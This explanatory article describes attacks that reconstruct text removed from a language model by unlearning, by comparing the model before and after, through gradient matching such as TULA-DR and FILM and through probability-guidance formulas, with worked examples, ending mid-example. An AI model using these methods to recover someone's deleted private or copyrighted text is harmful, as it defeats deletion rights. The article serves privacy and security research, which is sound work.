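# Recovering unlearned text by comparing a language model before and after unlearning

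## What is unlearning, and how could someone hold both models?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model after training. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text, and a developer may later find that some of that text is private, copyrighted or dangerous. The developer then adjusts the model or trains a replacement, aiming for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted text. The model before this step is the original model, and the model after it is the unlearned model. The texts to be removed make up the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set.

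Research on unlearning mostly tests whether the unlearned model alone still reveals the forget set. In a smaller body of work, which for language models dates mainly from 2024 to 2026, researchers assume that someone has also kept the original model, and they try to reconstruct the removed text from the differences between the two. This is called an unlearning inversion attack.

### How a language model holds text

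A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these next-token probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights. The models in the recovery experiments have between about one billion and thirteen billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

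Training sets the model's weights. For each training text, the training program computes a loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the training text slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this over a huge general collection of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, more specialised one.

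A model trained on the same text often enough may reproduce it word for word when given the opening. Researchers call this memorisation. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of unlearning tests, checks for it by prompting a model with the first tokens of a text from the forget set and comparing the continuation with the real one.

Perplexity expresses the average loss on a scale that is easier to read. For a text *x* of |*x*| tokens it is

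$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where the term inside the logarithm is the probability of the *i*-th token given all the tokens before it. If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. If it gave every token one chance in a hundred, the perplexity would be 100. A low value therefore means that the text is likely under the model, but this alone does not prove memorisation. A stock phrase such as "thank you for your help" has low perplexity under any competent model, whether or not a particular letter containing it was in the training data.

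### Why developers remove data

Privacy law is the oldest motive for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites both as reasons for work on unlearning. Lee and colleagues note that the GDPR sets a deadline of 30 days, so if two people ask for deletion 31 days apart, the developer cannot wait and handle both requests together, and has to process the second on a model that has already undergone the first. A developer who complies will therefore produce a series of model versions, each differing from the previous one by one batch of deletions.

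Copyright is another motive. Lee and colleagues point to lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI over training data. A third motive is to remove knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) observe in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that attackers find prompts that get around these refusals. If the developer had removed the dangerous knowledge, the model would reveal little of it even if such a prompt worked.

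A patient or a novelist wants particular sentences removed from the model, while a biosecurity expert wants it to lose a whole area of competence, however it might phrase that knowledge. The recovery experiments deal almost entirely with sentences, so their results apply most directly to privacy and copyright.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means training again without the forget set. Many researchers treat it as the gold standard because the new model has learned nothing from the removed texts. Retraining a large language model for every request costs far too much, so the experiments on language models use a reduced form of exact unlearning. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a publicly available pretrained model on a full dataset to get the original model, then fine-tune the same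 pretrained model on only the retain set to get the unlearned one. Because the pretraining is not repeated, this is a sound test for text that entered during fine-tuning, such as a hospital's records, but a weaker guide to text in the pretraining collection.

Approximate unlearning starts from the original model's weights and changes them until the model behaves roughly as a retrained one would. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses training by moving each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, so the words of those texts become less probable. Zhang and colleagues found that even a text that is already very improbable still produces a full-size update, so the weights keep changing and the model soon generates gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

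The other common methods also try to preserve the model's performance on the texts that should stay, known as the retain set. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them. Gradient difference minimises the loss on the retain set minus the loss on the forget set, so training lowers the first and raises the second. KL-regularised unlearning also raises the loss on the forget set, but it keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model. It does this by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

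Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, treats the texts in the forget set as examples of bad answers. It tracks the ratio *r* between the probability that the current model gives to such a text and the probability that the original model gave to it. The update equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start *r* is 1 and so is the multiplier. As the text becomes less probable, both fall towards zero and the updates fade, which slows the collapse. Developers often combine NPO with a term for the retain set.

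The survey *SoK* (2025) classifies gradient difference, the KL penalty and NPO as variants of gradient ascent. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this group, so the methods tested in the recovery experiments are not obsolete. The experiments leave out methods that only teach a model to answer "I don't know", because those suppress an output without trying to remove the information behind it.

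Approximate unlearning is imperfect even when nobody has the original model. Maini and colleagues tried four methods on a forget set that made up 1 per cent of the data, and a statistical test could still tell each resulting model from one that had never seen the removed texts. Of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested, all but one severely leaked the fact that the forget set had been in the training data. An attacker with both models may therefore exploit flaws that are already detectable in the unlearned model alone. The difference between the old and new weights also gives the attacker the sum of the unlearning updates, which all the methods above compute at least partly from the forget set.

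### Who could hold both models

The simplest case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Wu and colleagues note that users often save earlier versions, for instance as a base for their own fine-tuning. When the developer publishes an updated version after a deletion request, anyone who kept the old file can compare the two, and the developer cannot recall the old copies.

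Even when a model is closed, insiders may have access to both versions. *TRACE* (2026), a study of recovery by an attacker who knows none of the removed text, says companies keep old snapshots to roll back a faulty update, to audit or debug the system, or to introduce a new version in stages. Engineers, platform operators and auditors may therefore have legitimate access to the versions from before and after a deletion. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds business partners who run the model on their own machines under contract, and who already have the old weights when the developer sends the updated ones. Deleting stored snapshots would prevent some of this access, but it would not remove copies that others hold.

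Federated learning also gives participants both models by design. Many participants, such as a group of hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own records and sends only the resulting weight changes to a server, which merges them and sends everyone a new version. If one hospital unlearns a patient's record, every other hospital then holds the shared model from before and after. *TRACE* notes that the difference between the versions mainly reflects the deletion only if no other participant's update went in between them. That may be uncommon in a busy system with many contributors. It is more plausible in asynchronous federated learning, where the server can issue a new version without waiting to gather a round of updates.

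The remaining group can reach the model only through an application programming interface (API), a service that answers queries while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Wu and colleagues imagine an attacker who tried to extract certain texts before the update, saved the next-token probabilities, and tries again afterward. These records are less useful than a saved model because they cover only the passages the attacker queried, and if the new attempt produces different wording, the attacker can't get the old model's probabilities for what comes next. The attacker is better off if the provider keeps both versions online. Li and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for hazardous knowledge, in which ordinary users get the unlearned model and approved groups, such as security professionals and virology researchers, get the unrestricted one. An approved researcher could presumably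 query both.

These arguments rest on how developers store and distribute models. They show that someone could easily get both the original and unlearned models, but not how often anyone has used that access.

The scenarios involve two levels of access. White-box access means having both models' parameters. The holder can subtract one set of weights from the other, compute gradients, and run both models to obtain any probability they produce. Probability access means seeing next-token probabilities without the parameters, so the attacker can compare only how the two models score a given text. Du and colleagues consider an even narrower form, in which the API returns a single loss value for a submitted text. This may be enough for membership inference, which means determining only whether a given text was in the training data or among the removed data. But a loss value alone does not give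 the attacker any text they don't already have.

### What the experiments remove, and how they score recovery

Experimenters studying recovery need a forget set whose contents they know, so they can check a reconstruction against the original text. Four collections appear repeatedly in these studies.

- TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, whom the language model GPT-4 invented for the purpose. The standard forget sets cover 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, and recent work such as *ICCU* (2026) keeps to these splits.
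- MUSE-News, from Lee and colleagues, consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain.
- WMDP, from Li and colleagues, tests for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.
- RWKU, short for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning, supplies factual descriptions of well-known people and other public entities, of which *TRACE* uses about 6,200.

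In the WMDP results of both Wu and colleagues and *TRACE*, the text being recovered is harmless biomedical writing, not hazardous material. It comes from a companion collection that the benchmark provides as an example of knowledge a model should keep.

The usual measure of success is ROUGE-L recall. It takes the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the true text and the reconstruction, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the true text. If the true text is "the patient was treated for chronic asthma" and the attack produces "the patient was seen for asthma", the two share "the", "patient", "was", "for" and "asthma" in the same order. That is five of the seven true words, so the recall is 0.71. The attack missed "treated" and "chronic", so a reconstruction can score fairly high and still lose medical content.

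Averages of this score need a reference point, because unrelated texts of the same kind share many words. Maini and colleagues measured a recall of 0.36 on TOFU for Llama-2-7B before it had seen any of the invented authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning on them. Researchers therefore also report the share of removed texts that an attack recovers with recall at or above a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 1.0, this share is the exact-recovery rate, which the papers write as A-ESR 1.0. Many of them also report the share at a looser threshold of 0.9. The asthma sentence fails both, because one missing word in a seven-word text lowers recall to 0.86. The looser threshold makes a difference only for texts of ten words or more, which can miss one word and still reach 0.9.

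The two main studies apply the measure somewhat differently. Wu and colleagues give the attacker a prefix, the opening words of each removed text, and score the one continuation the attack generates from it. *TRACE* supplies no prefix in its main experiments, and it matches each true text with the most similar reconstruction in the attack's whole output. The two studies' percentages are therefore not directly comparable. The term "exact" is also slightly generous in both, because recall does not penalize extra words.

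### What the unlearned model adds

Comparing the two models is a somewhat odd approach, because the attacker already has the original, which learned from the forget set. Nothing the developer does later changes that copy. The attacker could try to extract the removed text from the original alone, using the ordinary techniques for extracting memorised text from language models.

The original model alone can often reproduce much of the text that was meant to be forgotten. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B for two passes over MUSE-News and prompted it with the first half of each passage in the forget set. This original model completed 38.4 per cent of the passages exactly, compared with 1.3 per cent for the retrained model. Retraining therefore removed nearly all of the verbatim recall from the new model but left the original model unchanged.

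Someone with only the original model cannot tell which training texts the developer would later remove. A model trained on all of TOFU, for example, has been trained on the 40 question-and-answer pairs in the smallest forget set along with 3,960 others and all of its pretraining data. Comparing a text's perplexity under the original and unlearned models helps identify what was removed. A text with low perplexity under both models is either retained training data or ordinary language, and one with high perplexity under both was probably never in the training data. A text with low perplexity under the original model and much higher perplexity under the unlearned model is a candidate for the forget set. Du and colleagues make the same observation about loss values, and remark that access to both models "emphasizes the 'non-existence' of the unlearned sample".

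Comparing the two models can help an attacker find sensitive material, because the forget set is likely to contain a higher proportion of it than the training data as a whole. People ask for records to be deleted because they find them embarrassing, publishers object to the use of their text, and developers remove knowledge they have judged dangerous.

The unlearned model may also help with text that the original has only partly memorised. If the original ranks the right word second or third, a large drop in that word's probability after unlearning is a reason to move it up. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in experiments on chest X-rays, celebrity faces and small pictures of objects, reconstruction worked better from the difference between the two models than from the original alone. This may not hold for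 text, because words are discrete and an attack cannot approach the right one by small adjustments, as it can with the brightness of a pixel.

A high recovery rate is thus hard to interpret by itself, because some of the text may have been extractable from the original model without any unlearning. The original-only baseline measures how much the same attacker, with the same prior knowledge and a similar amount of computation, can extract from the original model alone. Only recovery above that baseline is attributable to the unlearned model.

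## Can the change in the weights be turned back into text?

Gradient matching is the most direct way to use the weight difference. When a developer unlearns a text by gradient ascent, the weights move along the gradient of the loss on that text. A different text would usually have moved them in a different direction. The attacker therefore makes up a text, computes its gradient on the original model, and keeps adjusting the text until the gradient's direction matches that of the weight difference.

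### A worked example with three weights

Logistic regression is the simplest model that shows why this can work. It takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability *p* that the label is 1 rather than 0. If the true label is *y*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla L=(p-y)\,x$$

which is always a multiple of the input itself.

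Suppose the developer has to remove the example *x* = (2, −1, 0.5), which has label 1, and the original model gives it a probability of 0.8. The gradient is then −0.2 times *x*, or (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1). One step of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 adds a tenth of that to the weights. Subtracting the new weights from the old ones gives

$$\theta_{\text{original}}-\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=(0.04,\,-0.02,\,0.01)=0.02\,x$$

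so the weight difference is a scaled-down copy of the removed example. It points the opposite way from the gradient of the loss, because gradient ascent adds the gradient and the subtraction reverses it. An attacker who knows that the developer used gradient ascent can correct for this by reversing the sign of each candidate's gradient before comparing.

The attacker still does not know how large the example's numbers were, or even their sign, because (−2, 1, −0.5) with label 0 would have pushed the weights the same way. An attacker who knows the label can work out the sign. Many models also have an intercept, a constant that the model adds to the total, and the attacker can use it to find both the size and the sign. In the example the intercept's difference is 0.02, and dividing the other three differences by it gives (2, −1, 0.5) exactly.

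In a neural network, the gradient depends on the input in a more complicated way, so the attacker generally has to search for the input. The attacker usually scores each candidate by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the candidate's gradient and the weight difference. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so the attacker doesn't need to know the step size.

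### What blurs the signal

If the developer removes several examples in one step, their gradients add up. Suppose the same step also removes (1, 3, −2), which has label 1 and a predicted probability of 0.6. It contributes 0.1 × 0.4 × (1, 3, −2) = (0.04, 0.12, −0.08), and the weight difference becomes (0.08, 0.10, −0.07). An attacker who assumed that only one example was removed would find that (8, 10, −7) fits perfectly, although the training data never contained it. Even an attacker who knew there were two would have to work out six numbers from three. A neural network has far more weights than an input has numbers, so the sum may contain enough information to separate the examples, but the attacker has to search for all of them together.

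Repeated steps matter less in logistic regression, because each further step on the same example adds another multiple of *x*. In a neural network the gradient also depends on the current weights, so each step points in a slightly different direction, and the attacker sees only the total. The optimiser can also distort the direction. On its first step Adam, a common optimiser for language models, moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example with one removed input, that would leave a difference of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which keeps the signs of *x* but loses its proportions. The cosine similarity to *x* is still 0.88, so this distortion alone would not stop the attacker. Methods that also train on the retain set cause a different problem by adding gradients from texts the attacker is not looking for.

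### Recovering images and categories from classifiers

Gradient matching comes from research on federated learning, where several groups had shown that a server could reconstruct a participant's training images from the gradients it received. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang et al., 2024) applied the technique to unlearning, using the weight difference as an estimate of the gradient.

The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study is a company that hosts a model for its developer. It receives the weights from before and after unlearning but knows neither the training data nor the unlearning method. It starts from a dummy image and adjusts the pixels to increase the cosine similarity between the image's gradient and the weight difference. A second term in the objective penalises large jumps between neighbouring pixels, because natural images are mostly smooth. In the main experiments,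 Hu and colleagues gave the attacker the removed image's label. They point out that an attacker without the label could try each one in turn. They also got similar pictures when they let the search adjust the label as well, though this took more computation.

Hu and colleagues pretrained image classifiers on 80 per cent of a standard picture collection and fine-tuned them on the remaining 20 per cent. When they removed one picture with a single gradient step, as in the worked example, the main object in the recovered picture was recognisable. When they removed it by retraining instead, the object was recognisable only if the fine-tuning set was reduced to a handful of pictures. They attribute this to the randomness of training, which adds changes to the weights unrelated to the removed picture.

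Removing many pictures together also hurt recovery. When Hu and colleagues removed 128 at once, they selected five readable reconstructions to show, one of which contains a cat's eye. Some content can therefore survive in the summed gradient, but these selected examples don't measure how often it does. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to ordering. The removed pictures can appear in any order in the attacker's set of candidates, which makes it hard for the search to settle on one arrangement.

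A separate attack needs only the models' outputs. It recovers the category of the removed data, such as pictures of aeroplanes, but not what any of the pictures looked like. The attacker starts from random noise and repeatedly queries the original model to create ten artificial images for each class, adjusting them until the model assigns them to that class with near certainty. The attacker later sends the same images to the unlearned model and picks the class for which its confidence has fallen most. Hu and colleagues tested this on classifiers with ten classes and about 50 training pictures in each. When they used the approximate method to remove at least half of a class, the attack picked the right class in all ten cases. When they removed a tenth of a class, or about five pictures, it was right in nine. After retraining, it was right in nine cases when they had removed the whole class,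 but only three when they had removed a tenth of it.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, try to identify the forgotten class without the original model. They argue that developers normally overwrite the old version, so few attackers would have both. One method compares the unlearned model's weights with those of small auxiliary models that the attacker trains. Another generates a typical input for each class and looks for one that the model now predicts differently from the rest. They report that these methods can identify the forgotten class on four image collections and against five unlearning methods. They study only the removal of entire classes, which is the easiest case to detect, but their result means an attacker may not need both models to learn which class was removed.

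*ReTrace* (2026) changes how the attacker searches by using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. A generator proposes inputs and is rewarded based on the traces left by unlearning, so it gradually moves towards data resembling the forget set. According to a third-party summary by Papernotes, the tests included DistilBERT, a small language model, and the image classifier ResNet. *DRAUN* (Lamri, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studies reconstruction in federated learning, where a malicious server can exploit the updates that participants send when they unlearn something.

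### TULA-DR: gradient matching on text

The image attack works by making small adjustments, which words do not allow. Trying every possible text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different texts of only ten tokens.

Du and colleagues get around the problem with an attack called TULA-DR (Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack for Data Reconstruction), which targets language models that sort texts into categories. These models give every token in their vocabulary an embedding, a long list of numbers used in place of the token. The attacker starts with a random embedding for each position in the text and a random guess at the label. The embeddings need not match real words at first, so the attacker can adjust them in small steps, as with pixels.

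To score a guess, the attacker computes the gradient that the developer's unlearning algorithm would produce for it on the original model. If this gradient is *g* and the weight difference is Δθ, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=1-\frac{g\cdot\Delta\theta}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}$$

which is one minus their cosine similarity. It reaches zero when the guess would move the weights in exactly the observed direction.

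Left to itself, this search can drift to embeddings unlike those of any word. Du and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the embeddings' length, or norm. Writing the guessed embeddings as *x̂* and the embeddings of the |*V*| tokens in the vocabulary as *e*, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\hat{x}_i\rVert-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\lVert e_j\rVert\right)^2$$

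so the guess costs more as its average length departs from the vocabulary's average. After each step they also clip every coordinate of the guess, which means pulling it back if it lies above the largest or below the smallest value that any real token has in that coordinate. When the search stops improving, a decoding step converts each embedding into a token, most naturally the one whose embedding lies nearest.

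The attacker has to know the unlearning algorithm to compute *g*. Du and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such algorithms are not closely guarded and that a developer may have to describe the method to business partners. For some methods, a wrong guess would do little harm. Negative preference optimisation and the task-vector method both start with the same update as gradient ascent. In the task-vector method, the developer trains the model further on the unwanted text and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. If the forget set is a single text, the attacker would compute the same initial direction for all three methods. The attacker needs to know more when the unlearning method also uses the retain set, because part of the gradient then comes from texts that the attacker does not have.

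### How much text TULA-DR recovers

Du and colleagues tested the attack on two open language models, Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 short comments to predict something about the writer, then made it unlearn one comment. The comments come from SynthPAI, a collection that GPT-4 wrote while playing people of different ages and incomes. In the version called SynthPAI-age, the model predicts whether the writer is young or old.

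They scored the results with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, two relatives of ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 is the share of the true text's words that appear in the reconstruction in any order, and ROUGE-2 is the share of its pairs of neighbouring words that appear there. On SynthPAI-age, after unlearning by gradient ascent, the attack reached a ROUGE-1 of 81.0 per cent and a ROUGE-2 of 66.8 per cent on Pythia, so it recovered most of the words, largely in the right order. On OPT it reached 43.6 and 17.5 per cent, so it recovered fewer than half the words and usually got their order wrong.

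One of the removed comments was "Evolution inevitable; historic sites always layers deep!" The attack recovered all but the last word on Pythia. On OPT, it recovered several words but also inserted "horse" and "Hogwarts". Every OPT reconstruction that Du and colleagues print begins with "like" and ends in a stray "a", which suggests that their search regularly got stuck at both ends of the text. The models are nearly the same size, so the difference in recovery must come from something else in their design or training, or from how well the search suited each model.

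The other unlearning methods gave similar results. ROUGE-1 on Pythia ranged from 69.6 per cent under negative preference optimisation to 81.9 per cent under the task-vector method. On OPT it fell to 15.1 per cent under a method that pushes the model's predictions on the removed text away from the original ones.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that the recovered text came from the weight difference. Du and colleagues gave the publicly released Pythia and OPT models the first half of each of 100 comments, and the models could reproduce almost none of the rest, so the comments were probably not in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning then trained the models to predict an age group rather than the next word. An attacker would therefore probably have got little text by prompting the original model.

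The exact percentages are less reliable. Du and colleagues also tested the attack with parts left out. On Pythia under gradient ascent, the cosine loss alone gave a ROUGE-1 of 66.7 per cent, and adding only the clipping raised it to 92.6 per cent, well above the full attack's 81.0 per cent. Either the norm penalty hurts the attack in this setting or the averages vary a lot between sets of texts. The full attack's ROUGE-L score, 81.4 per cent, is also slightly higher than its ROUGE-1 score. That is impossible if both come from the same reconstructions, because two texts cannot share more words in order than in any order.

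The test was easy in some respects. The comments that Du and colleagues print are six to nine words long, and the researchers padded the texts to a fixed length, so the attacker did not have to work out where the text ended in a long document. Gradient ascent ran for four passes over the forget set, which is only four steps when the set holds one comment. The attack worked after these few steps, but the experiments do not show how well it would work on a long text or after a long unlearning run.

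### Removing more than one text

An appendix to the same study reports how the attack performs after the developer removes two to eight comments at once. The table gives the results, in per cent, for gradient ascent on SynthPAI-age.

| Comments removed together | Pythia ROUGE-1 | Pythia ROUGE-2 | OPT ROUGE-1 | OPT ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 16.7 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
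| 4 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 32.3 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 14.9 | 2.0 |

Most of the decline on Pythia comes when a second comment is added to the batch. The decline was more gradual under some other methods, such as negative preference optimisation, where ROUGE-1 on Pythia fell from 69.6 per cent for one comment to 47.9 for two and 29.1 for eight. Du and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger space the attacker has to search. They conclude that an attacker can still recover some keywords from a batch, but little of the sentence structure.

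Even the keywords recovered from OPT are doubtful. When Du and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with the ordinary distance between the two vectors, the search failed completely on Pythia, scoring zero, but still scored 11.6 per cent on OPT. The OPT scores of 12 to 18 per cent for batches are therefore not much better than a failed search's.

A developer could hardly rely on combining deletion requests for protection, since deadlines may leave no time to do so. But the smallest standard forget set in TOFU has 40 texts, five times the largest batch in this experiment.

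### Why text generators are harder

Each text given to a classifier has one correct label. TULA-DR has to guess this label along with the text, but in these experiments there were only two possible labels. For a text generator, the correct label at each position is the next token of the text the attacker is trying to find, so a wrong token in the guess affects the gradient twice, as an input to the model and as a target for its prediction. In the logistic-regression example, a single label determined whether the removed input was *x* or its negative. A text of 50 tokens has about 50 labels, each with tens of thousands of possible values.

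*TRACE* argues that gradient matching does not carry over to text generators because, without a label to anchor it, the search struggles to converge and often produces disjointed text. It makes the same objection to the image attack of Hu and colleagues, to TULA-DR and to *ReTrace*.

The closest experimental test uses a different attack, FILM, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2022 for federated learning. FILM uses gradients to identify the words in a training text, assembles them into sentences with a language model, and then uses the gradients again to improve the word order. *TRACE* applied FILM to LLaMA2-7B after the model had unlearned batches of eight texts, using the weight difference in place of the gradient.

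On TOFU under gradient ascent, FILM reached an average ROUGE-L recall of 0.44 and recovered one text in 80 (1.25 per cent) exactly. The average is not far above the 0.36 that Maini and colleagues measured for a model that had never seen the invented authors, although their test scored a single answer to a known question. Under gradient difference, which also trains on the retain set, FILM's recall fell to 0.24 and it recovered no text exactly. FILM did better on the news sentences of MUSE, recovering 10 per cent exactly under gradient ascent and 7.5 per cent under gradient difference.

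These results do not prove that the missing label caused the poor match, because the developer in this test also removed eight texts at once and ran several passes of unlearning, and either alone could have had that effect. TULA-DR lost most of its accuracy on batches of eight even though it had a label. To isolate the effect of the label, someone would have to remove a single text from a text generator in a single step and run the same attack.

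The same experiment included a simpler competing method, which ranks possible texts only by their perplexity under the original model. Like FILM, it takes its list of possible words from the weight difference, but it does not use gradients to put them in order. On TOFU under gradient ascent, it reached a recall of 0.60 and recovered 28.75 per cent of the texts exactly. Once the attacker knew roughly which words to look for, the original model's word probabilities were a much better guide to the sentences than the direction of the weight change.

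## Can differences in word probabilities complete a forgotten passage?

An attacker who has both models can also compare their predictions without examining the weights. The attacker gives both models the same opening words and looks for next words that are more probable under the original model than under the unlearned one. This requires only access to the models' probabilities, not gradients or knowledge of how the developer carried out the unlearning.

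### Comparing two versions of a small model

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019) developed this approach in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, using small language models, including one of the kind that suggests words on a phone keyboard. They considered an attacker who has two versions of a model, one trained with some extra text and one trained without it. In most of their experiments the extra text is new, so the later version has it. When a developer deletes text, the order is reversed, so the original model has the extra text and the unlearned model is the version without it.

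Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues retrained models from scratch for many of their comparisons, which therefore test exact unlearning more fully than the experiments on large language models do. They warn that a developer who honours a deletion request may expose the person's data by releasing the retrained model.

Their differential score adds up, over the words of a phrase, how much more probable each word is under the model that had the extra text. In the terms of deletion, the score of a phrase *x* is

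$$\mathrm{DS}(x)=\sum_{i}\Big[p_{\text{original}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})-p_{\text{unlearned}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

A relative version of the score divides each difference by the unlearned model's probability. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.011 under the original model and 0.001 under the unlearned model, and another has 0.51 and 0.50. Both add 0.01 to the plain score, but the first adds 10 to the relative score and the second only 0.02. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found the relative version less affected by random differences between training runs.

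Scoring every possible phrase would take far too long, so the method uses beam search, which builds phrases one word at a time. At each step, the program extends every phrase on its list by every word in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps only the best. A phrase whose first words score poorly drops off the list, even if its later words would have scored very well.

The researchers first planted invented five-word sentences, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in training collections of between 900,000 and 103 million tokens. In most cases, the search returned the planted sentence as its top result without being given any hint of what to look for. Sentences made of rare words were the easiest to find.

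They also tested real text, training one model on Reddit comments and another on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. When they compared the two models in a search starting with the word "Turkey", the second-best result was "Turkey searched an American plane", a phrase that occurs six times in the messages and never in the comments. When they ran the same search using only the model trained on both sources, the phrase was not among the top 10,000 results. This is an early measurement of how much a second model helps, and in this case the search needed it to rank the phrase highly.

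Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested four newsgroup phrases, and the search found none of them unless the attacker already knew how the phrase began. One word was enough for the phrase about Turkey, but "Iraq with an elected government", which occurs twice, required the first three of its five words. For "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", the correct ending ranked only third even when the attacker had every word but the last. The researchers attribute the difficulty to common words such as "the", which are about as probable with the extra text as without it. The score hardly rises at such a word, so the search tends to drop the phrase there.

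Some of the phrases with the highest relative scores, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", never occurred in the messages. The difference between the models was therefore a good guide to the topic of the extra text but unreliable for its wording.

### Deriving the guidance formula

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) combine the difference between the models with the models' predictions in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, a version of *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* under another title. They adapted this method, which they call reversed model guidance, from an attack that extracts training pictures from image generators.

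They treat unlearning as fine-tuning in reverse. If someone took the unlearned model and trained it on the forget set, its predictions should move back towards those of the original model. With enough of this training they would move past the original, towards the distribution of the forgotten text itself. Call this distribution *q*. It gives the probability of each next word in the removed texts, given the words before it. Wu and colleagues assume that the original model lies somewhere between the unlearned model and *q*, in the sense that

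$$p_{\text{original}}(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\;p_{\text{unlearned}}(v)^{1-\lambda}\;q(v)^{\lambda}$$

for every candidate next token *v*. All three probabilities depend on the same preceding words, and *Z* is a constant that makes the result add up to 1. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how far the original has moved towards *q*. This is a geometric mixture, which means that the logarithm of the original's probability is a weighted average of the other two logarithms, apart from the constant.

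The attacker knows both models' probabilities and wants *q*. Taking logarithms and moving the terms around gives

$$\lambda\log q(v)=\log p_{\text{original}}(v)-(1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(v)+\log Z$$

Dividing by λ, and writing *w* for 1/λ, gives the guidance formula

$$\log q(v)=\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(v)+w\,\big(\log p_{\text{original}}(v)-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(v)\big)+C$$

The constant *C* is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect which token scores highest. The attacker picks that token, adds it to the text, gives the longer text to both models and repeats the process.

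The guidance scale *w* sets how far the attacker extrapolates from the unlearned model through the original. At *w* = 1 the formula gives the original model's predictions. This is the right choice if λ is 1, because the original then already reproduces the forgotten text as well as possible. If the original has moved only halfway towards *q*, λ is 0.5 and the attacker should use *w* = 2. The attacker has to extrapolate further when the original has memorised less.

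At very large values of *w*, the formula ranks next words almost entirely by the ratio of the two probabilities. For a single word, the relative differential score of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues gives the same ranking. A moderate *w* favors words that are fairly probable in the original model and also less probable after unlearning. This should help with words like "the", which gain nothing from the comparison but can still rank first if the original model gives them a high probability.

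The assumption behind the formula is only roughly true. The formula uses one λ for the whole forget set, although models memorise some texts much better than others. The two models also come from separate fine-tuning runs, so some of the differences between them are unrelated to the forget set.

### A worked example with w = 2

Suppose a removed medical note contains the words "family history of diabetes", and the attacker has got as far as "family history of". For simplicity, assume that only three words can come next. With *w* = 2, the formula squares the original model's probability for each word, divides it by the unlearned model's, and scales the results to add up to 1.

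| Next word | Unlearned model | Original model | Original² ÷ unlearned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asthma | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.39 |
| diabetes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.533 | 0.51 |
| anaemia | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.113 | 0.11 |

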